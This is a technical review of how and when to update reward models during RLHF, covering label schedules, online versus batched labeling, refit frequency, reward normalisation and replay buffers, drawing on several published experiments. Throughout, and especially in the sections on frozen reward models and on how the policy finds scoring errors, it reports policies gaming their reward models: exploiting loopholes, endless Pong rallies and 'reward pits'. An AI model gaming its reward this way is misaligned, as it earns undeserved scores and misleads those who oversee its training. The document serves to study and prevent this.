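1. The annotator labels 500 pairs of clips from the starting policy, and the reward model trains on them.
2. The policy plays for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed.
3. The software picks random pairs of clips from those steps, and the annotator labels them.
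4. The reward model trains on 6,250 batches of 16 labels, drawn at random from the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the policy has played 50 million steps, which takes 500 rounds.

The protocol fixes the interval between refits and varies the number of labels in each round. After $t$ policy steps, the labeling rate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{t + 5{,}000{,}000}.$$

The labeling rate falls to half its initial value at 5 million steps and to one eleventh at 50 million. To spread the 6,300 later labels along this curve, the annotator must supply about 52 in the first round and about 5 in the last. Each round does the same amount of reward training while the pool of labels grows, so the number of passes through the pool falls from roughly 180 in the first round to 15 in the last. These figures don't account for the labels held out for validation.

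Christiano and colleagues had used nearly the same schedule for Atari a year earlier, with 500 labels at the start and a labeling rate that dropped every 5 million frames. For simulated robots, they collected a quarter of all labels (175 of 700) before training began. The labeling rate was then proportional to 2,000,000/($t$ + 2,000,000), so it halved after 2 million steps. They call this gradual decrease *label annealing*.

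The Atari curve and the language-model gate come from different formulas but distribute the labels similarly. The table shows the share of the later labels collected under each schedule by different points in a run.

| Share of the run completed | Language-model gate | Atari schedule | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 29% | 10% |
| 25% | 44% | 52% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 94% | 89% | 75% |
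| 90% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

The Atari schedule starts faster than the gate and also leaves more labels for the end. It collects 4% of the later labels during the last tenth of the run, while the gate collects 1%. In the worked example, that 1% is 500 labels for 200,000 episodes.

A more recent method instead lengthens the interval between labeling sessions as training proceeds. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, trained simulated robots on ratings, where a person grades a single clip, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Each session collects 10 ratings, or 20 for a humanoid robot. Every update therefore adds the same number of new labels, as in the language-model schedule, whereas the later Atari updates add only a handful.

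### The case for early labels

All these schedules put most of the labels early because a bad reward model can do lasting damage at the start. Christiano and colleagues worried that a policy might irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. They describe label annealing as a compromise between having good scores from the beginning and saving some labels for new situations the policy meets later. Kharyal and colleagues add that early ratings reduce the influence of the reward model's random starting weights. Longer intervals later give the policy time to adapt to each new reward, so the next clips are more informative.

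This reasoning conflicts with the need to avoid early overfitting. In their Atari experiments, for example, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for 200 passes on a pool of only 500 labels before starting policy training, to protect the policy from an untrained reward model. Their small network tolerated this, but a large language model might not.

Collecting labels early reduces overfitting because the pool grows sooner. Tying refits to the label count is risky, though, because many refits then happen while the pool is smallest. Under the language-model schedule, 10 of the 19 refits fall in the first 29% of the run. That is harmless with 10,000 initial labels, but if a run started with 100 labels and ended with 1,000, the same formula would place those 10 refits when the pool held 145 to 550 labels. The risk is greatest for a reward model that keeps its weights between refits.

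The developer can instead collect labels quickly but refit infrequently at first. In the small run, refits might come at 200 and 400 labels, then at every further 100. This gives 7 refits before the end of the run, only 2 of them on 400 or fewer labels. The reward is cruder until the refit at 400 labels, which comes 18% of the way through the run. None of these groups tested such a combination.

Collecting most labels early also leaves few for the end of the run. In the worked example, 47,500 of the 60,000 labels are due by the halfway point, and only 3,125 cover the last 500,000 episodes. If the policy starts earning undeserved reward in a new way near the end, the reward model may have too few examples of it to learn from.

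#### Tests of the timing

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks for learning from preferences, includes the closest thing to a controlled test of label timing. It compares constant, falling and rising numbers of queries per session, with the same total. The first session of the falling schedule had twice as many queries as that of the constant schedule, and the first session of the rising schedule had half as many. Each result averages ten runs on simulated walking or robot-arm tasks, with an annotator that made no mistakes.

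Neither alternative brought a large gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues describe both as less effective than the constant schedule. They suggest that a schedule that adapts during training might do better. However, they used the PEBBLE method, whose initial exploration phase provides varied clips and may make a large first session less important. An error-free annotator also removes much of the risk of a small first pool.

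Kharyal and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of their method on three simulated tasks. In two of them, either the falling schedule or their rule for choosing clips was enough to maintain the policy's performance, and using both brought small but consistent improvements. When they gave the falling schedule to competing methods, those methods did the same or worse.

The advantage of early labels is therefore less certain than their popularity suggests. In simulated control, moderate changes in label timing seem to matter little. None of these experiments compared schedules on a language model, where the starting policy already produces sensible text but the labels are much noisier.

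### Pausing the policy or letting it continue

When labels are late, the developer has to either leave machines idle or keep training with an old reward model. Suppose the policy in the worked example can train on 20,000 episodes an hour, so the run needs 100 hours of computation. At first, the gate requires about 1,000 new labels an hour. The table shows what happens, with and without the gate, if the annotators supply only 500 or 250 an hour.

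| Labels an hour | Duration with the gate | Labels at 1 million episodes, with the gate | Duration without the gate | Labels at 1 million episodes, without the gate | Labels at the end, without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125 hours | 47,500 | 100 hours | 35,000 | 60,000 |
| 250 | 213 hours | 47,500 | 100 hours | 22,500 | 35,000 |

At 500 labels an hour, the policy starts at half speed and reaches full speed at the halfway point. The runs with and without the gate both end with 60,000 labels. The gate's extra 25 hours only make the labels arrive earlier in training, and the tests by Lee and colleagues give little reason to think that this helps much. At 250 an hour, the choice matters more because the run without a gate ends with 25,000 fewer labels. A gate is thus most useful for protecting against a large shortfall, and less useful for enforcing a particular curve.

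Idle machines may cost less than expected. Christiano and colleagues rented a machine for about $700 a month, or roughly a dollar an hour, so 25 idle hours would have cost them about $25. Even at $100 an hour, the same idle time would cost $2,500. Lambert estimates that each label costs a dollar or more, so 50,000 labels would cost at least $50,000. For many developers, the delay will matter more than the cost of idle machines.

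When people label in sessions, the wait between sessions can rule out pausing the policy for new labels. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human annotators, someone labeled clips about every six hours, and the policy completed about 12 rounds between sessions. At that pace, 500 rounds take about 250 hours. If the policy had paused after every round until the next session, the run would have taken about 3,000 hours, or 125 days.

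Letting it continue meant the reward model often trained without new labels. If it kept to 6,250 batches a round, 11 of every 12 refits used an unchanged pool. New labels also arrived all at once. On the full schedule, the first session would have added about 565 labels to the initial pool of 500, more than doubling it.

In most games, the delayed human labels led to about the same policy performance as simulated labels that arrived after every round. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to labeling errors and to the annotators' own ideas of good play. In Pong, for example, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The comparison is weak evidence that a delay of 12 rounds is safe, because it changes both the annotator and the delay, and only one human-labeled run per game was available for examining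 the reward model.

Irregular labeling caused more visible trouble for Christiano and colleagues, who describe no rule that made the policy wait. Progress on Hopper, a simulated robot, was uneven because a contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule. In Atari games, human labels often did only as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. The group suspected labeling errors, disagreements between labelers, and bursts of labeling that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. A limit on outstanding requests would spread the queries over more of the run, while a gate on the policy wouldn't prevent such bursts.

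Much longer delays are dangerous. Ibarz and colleagues froze fully trained reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained with continuing labels, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed, because the policies found loopholes in the reward model and there were no new labels to correct them. With continuing labels, such drops were only temporary.

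Christiano and colleagues saw a related failure when they collected all their labels at the start. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Both experiments are extreme cases because the reward model never changed again, so we can't tell from them how many steps a policy can safely take between updates. They do show that a label trigger without a gate is a poor choice if labeling might stop for good.

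#### A limit on the reward model's age

A compromise is to pause the policy only after it has trained for a set number of episodes since the last refit. With a limit of 100,000 episodes, the policy in the worked example could run for five hours without a refit. A short interruption in labeling would not pause training, but a long one would pause it before the reward model became badly out of date. The limit would also shorten the last stretch of the gated schedule, where the policy trains for 447,000 episodes on one reward model, but the developer would need to save some labels for the end.

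Only a refit that adds a useful number of labels should reset the episode limit. Otherwise, a refit on two new labels would let the policy train for another 100,000 episodes.

#### Which labels to count

A label-count gate is reliable only if the labels are counted correctly. Ziegler and colleagues include repeated answers to the same query in their totals, so 2,500 new labels cover only about 2,080 different queries. They also include answers to validation queries, which should not count toward the gate until they join the training data.

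Clips that an annotator couldn't compare should not count towards a gate, since they never enter the pool. Whether ties should count is less clear, because an informative query can also produce a tie. On a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing queries for an annotator that reported near-equal clips as ties. Choosing the queries on which the reward model was least certain produced more ties than the other methods, but the resulting policies earned higher returns. The developer might therefore count ties towards later gates but report them separately, so that a run of only ties isn't mistaken for progress.

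If labels count toward the gate as soon as they arrive, a careless worker's answers can open it before anyone has checked them, but waiting for quality checks makes the policy wait longer. Ziegler and colleagues found that making their labeling company's quality checks fast enough for online training took significant work.

#### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of a label-count gate. When Ziegler and colleagues compared online with offline collection, they changed both when the labels arrived and which policy's outputs people labeled. Their public code doesn't provide direct evidence either, because it covers only the offline case, which doesn't need a rising gate.

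A simulated annotator with an artificial delay would be enough for a proper test of whether pausing for late labels produces a better policy. Two sets of runs would use the same labeling speed, total number of labels, and number of labels between refits, but only one set would pause when labels were late. Each set would need several random seeds, and the hidden true reward would be used to compare the resulting policies.

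## Choosing how often to update

The time between updates determines how far the policy moves before the reward model learns from its new behaviour. In experiments, some updating has usually worked better than none, but results differ on how often to do it. In one comparison, updating after every 64 labels worked best. In another, retraining the reward model more often made the policy worse.

These experiments changed other things besides the interval. With shorter intervals, people label outputs from a more recent version of the policy, but the developer may have to retrain the reward model more often and interrupt policy training each time.

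### No updates against some updates

To test which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that collected every label at the start of training. They used 700 labels on simulated robots, averaging five runs, and 5,500 labels on Atari games, averaging three runs in most cases. A simulated annotator answered the queries, so label quality didn't depend on when the labels were collected.

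The group attributed this version's poor performance to distribution shift, which left the reward model with only part of the true reward.

The endless rallies in Pong are a good example. An untrained policy loses most of its points, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few scored ones. A reward model trained on these clips could learn that losing a point is bad without learning that scoring one is good. It would then give high reward to a policy that returns the ball forever. Labels on later play, when the policy could return the ball and sometimes score, might have corrected the error.

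Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline data collection for summarization, with 60,000 human labels in each case. For Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online policy 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. For news articles, the table gives 65%.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Each figure in the table comes from 1,024 posts or articles, each judged by three people, so the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points and a seven-point gap is unlikely to come from the choice of posts alone. The 64% figure is safer to use because the paper describes how the group obtained it.

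Both figures favour online collection, but neither accounts for variation between training runs, which may explain why the policy trained with 60,000 labels did worse than the one trained with 30,000 on Reddit posts. The online policy also scored higher than the offline one on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries, averaging 28.7 against 25.6 on news articles but only 11.2 against 11.1 on Reddit posts. The group warned that even the larger gap might be mostly noise.

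The comparison may also have been unfair. The group collected the offline labels as quickly as the online ones, so the offline labels didn't benefit from slower, more careful checks. The final judges also came from the same company as the training labelers and followed the same instructions. If these labelers rewarded copying because it was quick to check, the online policy had more opportunity to learn to copy. However, the group found that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate, which supports the labelers' preference.

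On the style tasks, where each policy had 5,000 labels, judges chose the online policy 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for vivid description. The group thought the results might be this close because these tasks need little data.

### The case for batches

Although online collection produced better summaries, Ziegler and colleagues planned to use batched collection in future. They could often debug an online run only by briefly switching it to offline training. They also tended to discover drops in label quality only after a run had finished. They considered data quality the main limit on their results and thought online collection had lowered it.

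The group expected that waiting longer for each batch of labels would do little harm. They cited an earlier dialogue experiment in which online and batched training performed similarly in simulation. But they hadn't compared the two on their own tasks, so their recommendation is based mainly on the practical problems they had run into.

### Updating after every 64 labels

A later study at Google DeepMind gave stronger evidence for continuous updates. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. The simulated annotator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It sampled each winner from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels contained some noise.

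The group tested four ways of using these labels.

| Version | Source of the labeled outputs | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | One fit, after all the labels have arrived | Trained once |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Trained again from the start on all labels so far | Restarted from the original model each round |
| Online | The current policy | Adjusted after every 64 labels | Adjusted after every 64 labels |
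| Online with uncertainty | The current policy, using the pair with the most uncertain result | As in the online version, with an added uncertainty model | As in the online version |

Each policy's score was how often the annotator preferred its responses to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The version guided by uncertainty did best, needing fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000.

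This version updates its main reward model very often but trains it on each label only once, taking one gradient step per batch of 64. In the earlier example of a growing pool, the reward model trained on each of the first hundred labels about 23 times.

The online versions also have no starting threshold, so the policy takes its first step after 64 labels, when the reward model's final layers are still close to their random initial weights. Those first scores can't be reliable, but the policy changes only slightly before the next labels arrive.

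#### Limits of the comparison

The tenfold saving can't be credited to shorter intervals alone. The online versions kept training the same policy, whereas the periodic version restarted it every round. The online versions also had an added term that kept training from collapsing, and they learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 outputs, while offline training used random pairs. The group developed each version by trial and error and did not publish enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

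The periodic version is also a poor test of batching with few labels. Its first round ends at 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 the annotator had not yet compared any outputs from a trained policy. The group did not test rounds of 1,000 or 5,000 labels.

They avoided short rounds because retraining the reward model from scratch so often takes a lot of compute. If the model makes one pass through all the labels so far in every round, smaller rounds mean more total training for the same number of labels.

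| Labels in total | Labels per round | Label uses in reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 25,600 | 0.9 million |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 20 million |
| 200,000 | 64 | 313 million |
| 5,000 | 500 | 27,500 |

The compute needed to refit the reward model is a serious problem at 200,000 labels but not at 5,000. In a small run, restarting the policy would probably take more compute than refitting the reward model.

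The online versions need fewer labels partly because they use more computation. For every 64 labels, the policy generates 16 outputs for each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 in total. That is 32 outputs per label, or about 640,000 over a run with 20,000 labels. When a human label costs a dollar or more, the extra computation is probably worth it.

Waiting for human labels may be a bigger obstacle. The simulated annotator supplied labels on demand, but 20,000 human labels in batches of 64 would require 313 deliveries. If each batch took an hour to label and check, the policy would spend 13 days waiting. Batches of 1,000 would require only 20 deliveries, and the labelers could work for longer without interruption.

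#### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also projected that their best version would match a billion offline labels with only a million of its own, a 1,000-fold gain. They obtained this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the win rate against the original model and $n$ is the number of labels. The constant $a$ sets the number of labels at which the curve reaches 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

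The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as any offline run used. The projection also depends heavily on the fitted values of $b$. At equal win rates, the number of offline labels is proportional to the number of online labels raised to the power $b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}$. The measured gain was tenfold, with 20,000 online labels matching 200,000 offline ones. The projection multiplies the first number by 50 and the second by 5,000, which requires $b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}$ to be about 2.2, because $50^{2.2} \approx 5{,}000$. If the true ratio were 1.5, a million online labels would match only about 71 million offline ones, a 71-fold gain.

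### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

The best version also chooses which outputs the annotator compares. The group attached 100 small scoring networks, or *heads*, to its shared language network to estimate what the reward model has yet to learn. Each head adds the outputs of two parts, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels.

Training should bring the heads' predictions together where there are many labels, but the fixed random parts keep them apart where there are few. Disagreement between heads is therefore a sign that a label would be useful. The uncertainty model adds less than 5% to the parameter count, and training it does not change the shared network.

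For each prompt, the policy generates 16 outputs, which form 120 possible pairs. Every head predicts the probability that the first output in a pair would be preferred. The software then selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

High variance means that the heads' predictions differ, not that the outputs are close in quality. If all the heads predict 50%, the variance is zero, because they all rate the outputs as about equally good. If half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the annotator's choice will contradict the predictions of half the heads.

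In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." This example used the initial reward model, so the method can avoid near-duplicates before any labels arrive. This should help human labelers too, since they often disagree about very similar outputs.

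Christiano and colleagues had less success with a simpler method. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. This may be because three models give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, or because the method chose from all the clips and so could concentrate the labels on a few unusual situations. Asghari and colleagues instead selected one pair for every prompt, which kept the full range of prompts.

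### Retraining without new labels

A developer can also retrain the reward model on the labels already in the pool. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave more weight to comparisons between outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the original policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a comparison is

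$$r = \frac{\pi_i(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)\,\pi_i(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_1(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)\,\pi_1(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}.$$

For example, if the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen output and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This method, called *importance weighting*, requires no new labels or outputs to train the reward model.

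Reweighting can help when a reward model is too limited to fit every kind of output well, because it puts more weight on fitting the outputs the policy currently produces. In a two-dimensional test problem with a tiny reward model, policies trained this way came close to the best possible result in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

It is much less suitable for a small pool. Ackermann and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward model's expected loss on the current policy's outputs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

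$$4W\mathfrak{R}_N + WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, $W$ is the largest weight allowed, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily this kind of reward model can fit random noise. Raising $W$ from 1 to 10 requires 100 times as many labels to keep the second term the same.

If a behavior that was rare at first becomes common in the policy's outputs, such as copying a post's opening words, reweighting makes the reward model depend heavily on the few early labels for outputs that show it.

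In their language experiments, the group avoided extreme weights by using

$$w = \left(\frac{r}{0.9+0.1r}\right)^{0.001}.$$

This formula removes almost all of the original differences. No comparison can have a weight above 1.0023, and even a pair that has become $e^{40}$ times less likely has a weight of about 0.96. The weights themselves are therefore unlikely to have a large effect.

#### Where the improvement came from

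The main experiment used a 1-billion-parameter policy and about 278,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The original policy wrote all the summaries, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons. The group retrained the reward model after every 100,000 outputs from the policy. After three stages of training, the policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO, averaged over three runs.

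They had changed two other parts of the training. At the start of each stage, they replaced the reference model for the KL penalty with the latest policy. They also reset PPO's *value network*, which predicts how much reward to expect, and the optimiser's record of earlier gradients. They tested these changes in single runs.

| Version | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
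| PPO with resets, original reward model | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference at each stage, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 percentage points, about two-thirds of the full method's 12.1-point gain. Retraining the reward model may account for much of the rest, but each version was run only once. No version retrained the reward model with equal weights, so it's unclear whether the reweighting mattered or retraining alone would have been enough.

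#### Why frequent retraining did worse

Ackermann and colleagues also tried shorter intervals, again with one run each. Retraining after every 10,000 outputs led to a significantly worse policy than retraining less often. With longer intervals, the policy also achieved a higher true score at the same distance from the original policy.

The group's explanation involves the value network, which predicts the reward an output will earn. PPO makes an output more likely if its reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. Suppose outputs for a prompt usually earn 0.5, and a new one earns 0.8. An accurate value network would predict 0.5, giving an advantage of 0.3, so PPO would make the new output more likely. If an untrained network predicts 2.0, the advantage is −1.2, and PPO makes a good output less likely.

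The group reset the value network at every retraining, so the network had to relearn its predictions. Its error stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 outputs after each reset. When the group retrained every 10,000 outputs, they reset the network before it became accurate.

This explanation fits the evidence, but the group offered it only as a hypothesis and did not test frequent retraining without the resets. The KL penalty's moving reference is another possible cause. The penalty applies only to how far the policy has moved since the last retraining, so frequent retraining lets the policy drift from the original model in many small steps.

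Shorter intervals did have an advantage early in training, so they might suit a run with little computing time for the policy. But each retraining took 52 minutes on the group's hardware, while training the policy on 100,000 outputs took 169 minutes. Retraining every 10,000 outputs would add about 25 hours to a 300,000-output run that otherwise takes about 9.

### Four rounds of 1,000 labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studies a setting closer to a run with few annotations. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the annotator. In each of four rounds, the annotator compared the latest policy's answers for each of 1,000 instructions. A new reward model with 70 million parameters then trained on the labels for five epochs, and the policy trained on its scores for 6,000 PPO steps. Most results are averages over eight runs.

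The researchers compared training on only the newest 1,000 labels, on 1,000 labels drawn evenly from all the rounds, and on all the labels combined, which came to 4,000 by the last round. Combining all the labels worked best, and drawing evenly from all the rounds worked slightly better than using only the newest labels.

The version that used only the newest labels gives unusually clear evidence that labeling current outputs helps. Its first and last rounds both trained the reward model on 1,000 labels and started the policy from the same original model, so they differed mainly in which policy had written the labeled outputs. In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 from the original model. In the fourth and last round, the score stayed above zero even at high divergences. This version had only four runs, but the other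 versions also avoided the collapse.

Fresh labels are therefore valuable, but the old ones are still useful. Keeping all 4,000 labels helped more than changing the mixture within a set of 1,000. However, the experiment doesn't show that four rounds are better than one large round, because no version collected 4,000 labels from the original policy.

The researchers also tried to preserve earlier information by combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights was no better than using the newest model alone. By round four, with 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the result of combining all the labels. But both methods require every saved model to score each output, while combining the labels requires only one.

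#### Restarting the policy between rounds

The policy for a new round can start from the original model, from the previous round's policy, or from a mixture of the two. If $s_k$ stands for the policy's weights at the start of round $k$ and $f_k$ for its weights at the end, the rule is

$$s_k = (1-\eta)\,s_{k-1} + \eta\,f_{k-1}.$$

The policy restarts from the original model each round if $\eta = 0$ and continues from where it finished the last round if $\eta = 1$. With values in between, it keeps part of what it learned in the last round.

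Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued training without a restart couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and their average true score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the outputs. By then the reward model may correctly score bad behaviour low, but the policy can't easily learn better behaviour if it rarely produces alternatives.

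Mixing the two sets of weights gave steady improvement on average and worked better with the larger reward model, but it did not fix the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

Restarting the policy is especially useful when the first labels are few, because it removes what the policy learned from the early reward model's mistakes, which resetting the reward model alone can't do. However, the policy then has to train from scratch in every round, so restarting is less worthwhile once the reward model is reliable.

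### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in whether an update brings new labels and in how much of the training it resets.

| Experiment | New labels with each update | What restarts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | Nothing | Much better than collecting all labels at the start |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | Reward model | Better than offline for summaries, about equal for style |
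| Asghari and colleagues, online versions | Yes | Nothing | Much better than offline, with other changes to training |
| Ackermann and colleagues | No | Reward model, value network, optimiser and KL reference | Worse when updates are very frequent |
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | Yes | Reward model, and the policy in the best version | Later rounds better than the first |

The number of policy outputs between updates doesn't explain the disagreement. Asghari and colleagues updated their reward model after every 2,048 outputs, more often than the 10,000-output interval that failed for Ackermann and colleagues. But each of their updates was a single gradient step, so the scores changed only slightly, while Ackermann and colleagues trained a new reward model every time.

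The policy algorithms also respond differently to a change in reward. Asghari and colleagues' training signal for each output was the predicted probability that it would beat another output, minus one half. This signal comes directly from the reward model, so no value network has to learn new predictions. With PPO and a full reset, training is unreliable for a period after every update.

The amount of policy training between reward model updates may also explain why continuing the same policy worked in one experiment and failed in another. In the online versions, the policy took only one or two steps before new labels could correct the reward model. In the four-round experiment, it took 6,000 PPO steps on one reward model with a very weak KL penalty, which was long enough for bad behavior to become entrenched.

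The best-supported reason to update the reward model often is to train it on labels of the policy's current outputs. These labels helped when the number of training labels stayed the same, both in the four-round experiment and, less certainly, for summaries. Larger pools of labels also helped. There is much less evidence for refitting on an unchanged pool, since most of the gain in the only experiment on this came from a different KL reference.

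Batched rounds are therefore a sensible default when the developer can collect at most a few thousand labels. For example, the developer could collect 4,000 labels in four rounds of 1,000. Each round, they would retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and, at least in the early rounds, restart the policy from the original model. If the developer uses PPO and resets the value network, each round of policy training should last several times as long as the value network takes to become accurate. In the summary experiment, the value network needed 20,000 outputs, which would be a fifth of a 100,000-output round but four-fifths of a 25,000-output round.

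Updating the reward model after every small batch of labels is more attractive when labels arrive within minutes and the policy algorithm doesn't need a value network. The reward model should then take only about one step on the new labels, because making several passes through the whole pool each time would bring back the early overfitting that the single-step method avoids.

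## Keeping the policy stable when the reward changes

Each update to the reward model changes the reward partway through policy training, which can destabilise the policy in two ways. First, the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model scores too high, so it changes direction when an update introduces new errors. Second, training continues from behaviour and value estimates learned under the old reward, which may not suit the new one. Most stabilising methods address only the second problem.

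### How the policy finds scoring errors

A reward model can be right on average and still reward the policy for errors, because training favours outputs with high scores, and high scores are partly due to error. Suppose each score is the sum of the true reward, with variance $v$, and an independent error, with mean zero and variance $s$, and both are normally distributed over the original model's outputs. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then raises the average true reward by $v/\beta$ and the average error by $s/\beta$.

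With $v = 0.8$, $s = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the average score rises by 2.0 but the true reward by only 1.6. If overfitting swapped the two variances, so that $v = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$, the true reward would rise by only 0.4, but the score would still rise by 2.0 and the policy's training curve would look the same. The true reward never falls in this simple model, but outside it the true reward can fall when the largest errors are on outputs that are actually bad.

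In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, annotators for Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In other games, annotators preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the policy repeated the same fruitless movements. Even a reward model that closely matched the true score over 1,000 steps could be exploited if it gave the reward slightly too early or late.

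### A refit that changes only the scale

An update can disturb the policy even if it doesn't change which outputs the reward model prefers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model writes A 10% of the time and B 90%. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.4. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.8/0.4} = e^2 \approx 7.4$.

The developer then refits the reward model. Every difference between scores doubles, which could happen after extra passes over the same labels. Every ranking stays the same, so accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't change, but the odds of A are now multiplied by $e^4 \approx 55$.

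| | Before the refit | After the refit | After the refit, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap between A and B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Optimal share of answer A | 45% | 86% | 45% |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.41 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, because the optimal policy depends only on $r/\beta$. Although $\beta$ itself has not changed, the KL penalty is now half as strong relative to the reward, and the policy can move nearly four times as far from the reference model.

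Normalisation corrects this. The software scores a sample of outputs, subtracts the mean $m$ from each score and divides by the standard deviation $s$:

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{r - m}{s}.$$

If the standard deviation was 1 before the refit, it is 2 afterwards, and dividing by 2 restores the gap of 0.8. But normalisation can't correct a change in the rankings or a change that widens some gaps more than others.

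### Two ways to normalise

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores using outputs from the original language model. These outputs come from the same distribution every time the reward model is refit, so a change in the policy can't alter the scale.

The mean matters too, because some rewards were fixed numbers. Summaries without a line break in the required range and story continuations without a full stop in the right place received −1, regardless of their reward model score. On the normalised scale, −1 is one standard deviation below the original model's average. If a refit had lowered every other score by 5 and the software hadn't corrected for it, −1 would have become one of the best rewards available, and the policy would have learned to leave out the line break.

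In the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues normalised the rewards every 100,000 steps to mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, measured over all the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by trial and found it important for stability, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of the reward. They also tried two algorithms that predict the whole distribution of future rewards, one of which should have reduced this sensitivity, but couldn't get either to train stably.

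If rewards are normalised over the pool of labelled clips, their scale can change even when the reward model doesn't, because the pool changes during the run. Suppose the clips labelled so far have raw scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an equal number of clips from a better policy arrive with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The combined standard deviation is about 1.8, so normalising to a standard deviation of 0.05 now turns a raw difference of 1 into 0.028 instead of 0.05. A fixed reference sample avoids this problem, but it may contain none of the behaviour that the policy shows late in training.

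The Atari method had no KL penalty, but its rewards had to stay in balance with an imitation term in the loss. This term encouraged the policy to value the expert's action at least 1 point above any other. When the rewards' standard deviation is 0.05, that margin equals 20 steps of reward at one standard deviation above the mean. Doubling the rewards would cut it to 10 steps, weakening the demonstrations' influence.

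### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Many control algorithms store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. Each entry normally records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. After the reward model changes, the stored rewards are out of date.

Suppose the old reward model gave a certain movement 0.5 and the new one gives it −0.2. If three-quarters of the stored examples of this movement have the old reward, their average reward is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times (-0.2) = 0.325$. The policy still learns that the movement is good, although the latest labels show it is bad.

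Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from recent behaviour, but these need much more experience. *PEBBLE* keeps the buffer and, after each update to the reward model, uses the new model to recompute the reward for every stored step. This also replaces the novelty rewards from the exploration phase, which makes the experience from that phase useful for the actual task.

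Ibarz and colleagues computed rewards with the current reward model whenever they drew a training batch, instead of storing them. Their policy trained on 32 steps of experience after every 4 steps of play, or about 800,000 in each round of 100,000 steps of play. Relabelling a full buffer of a million entries once a round would have taken a similar amount of computation and also given the policy only current rewards.

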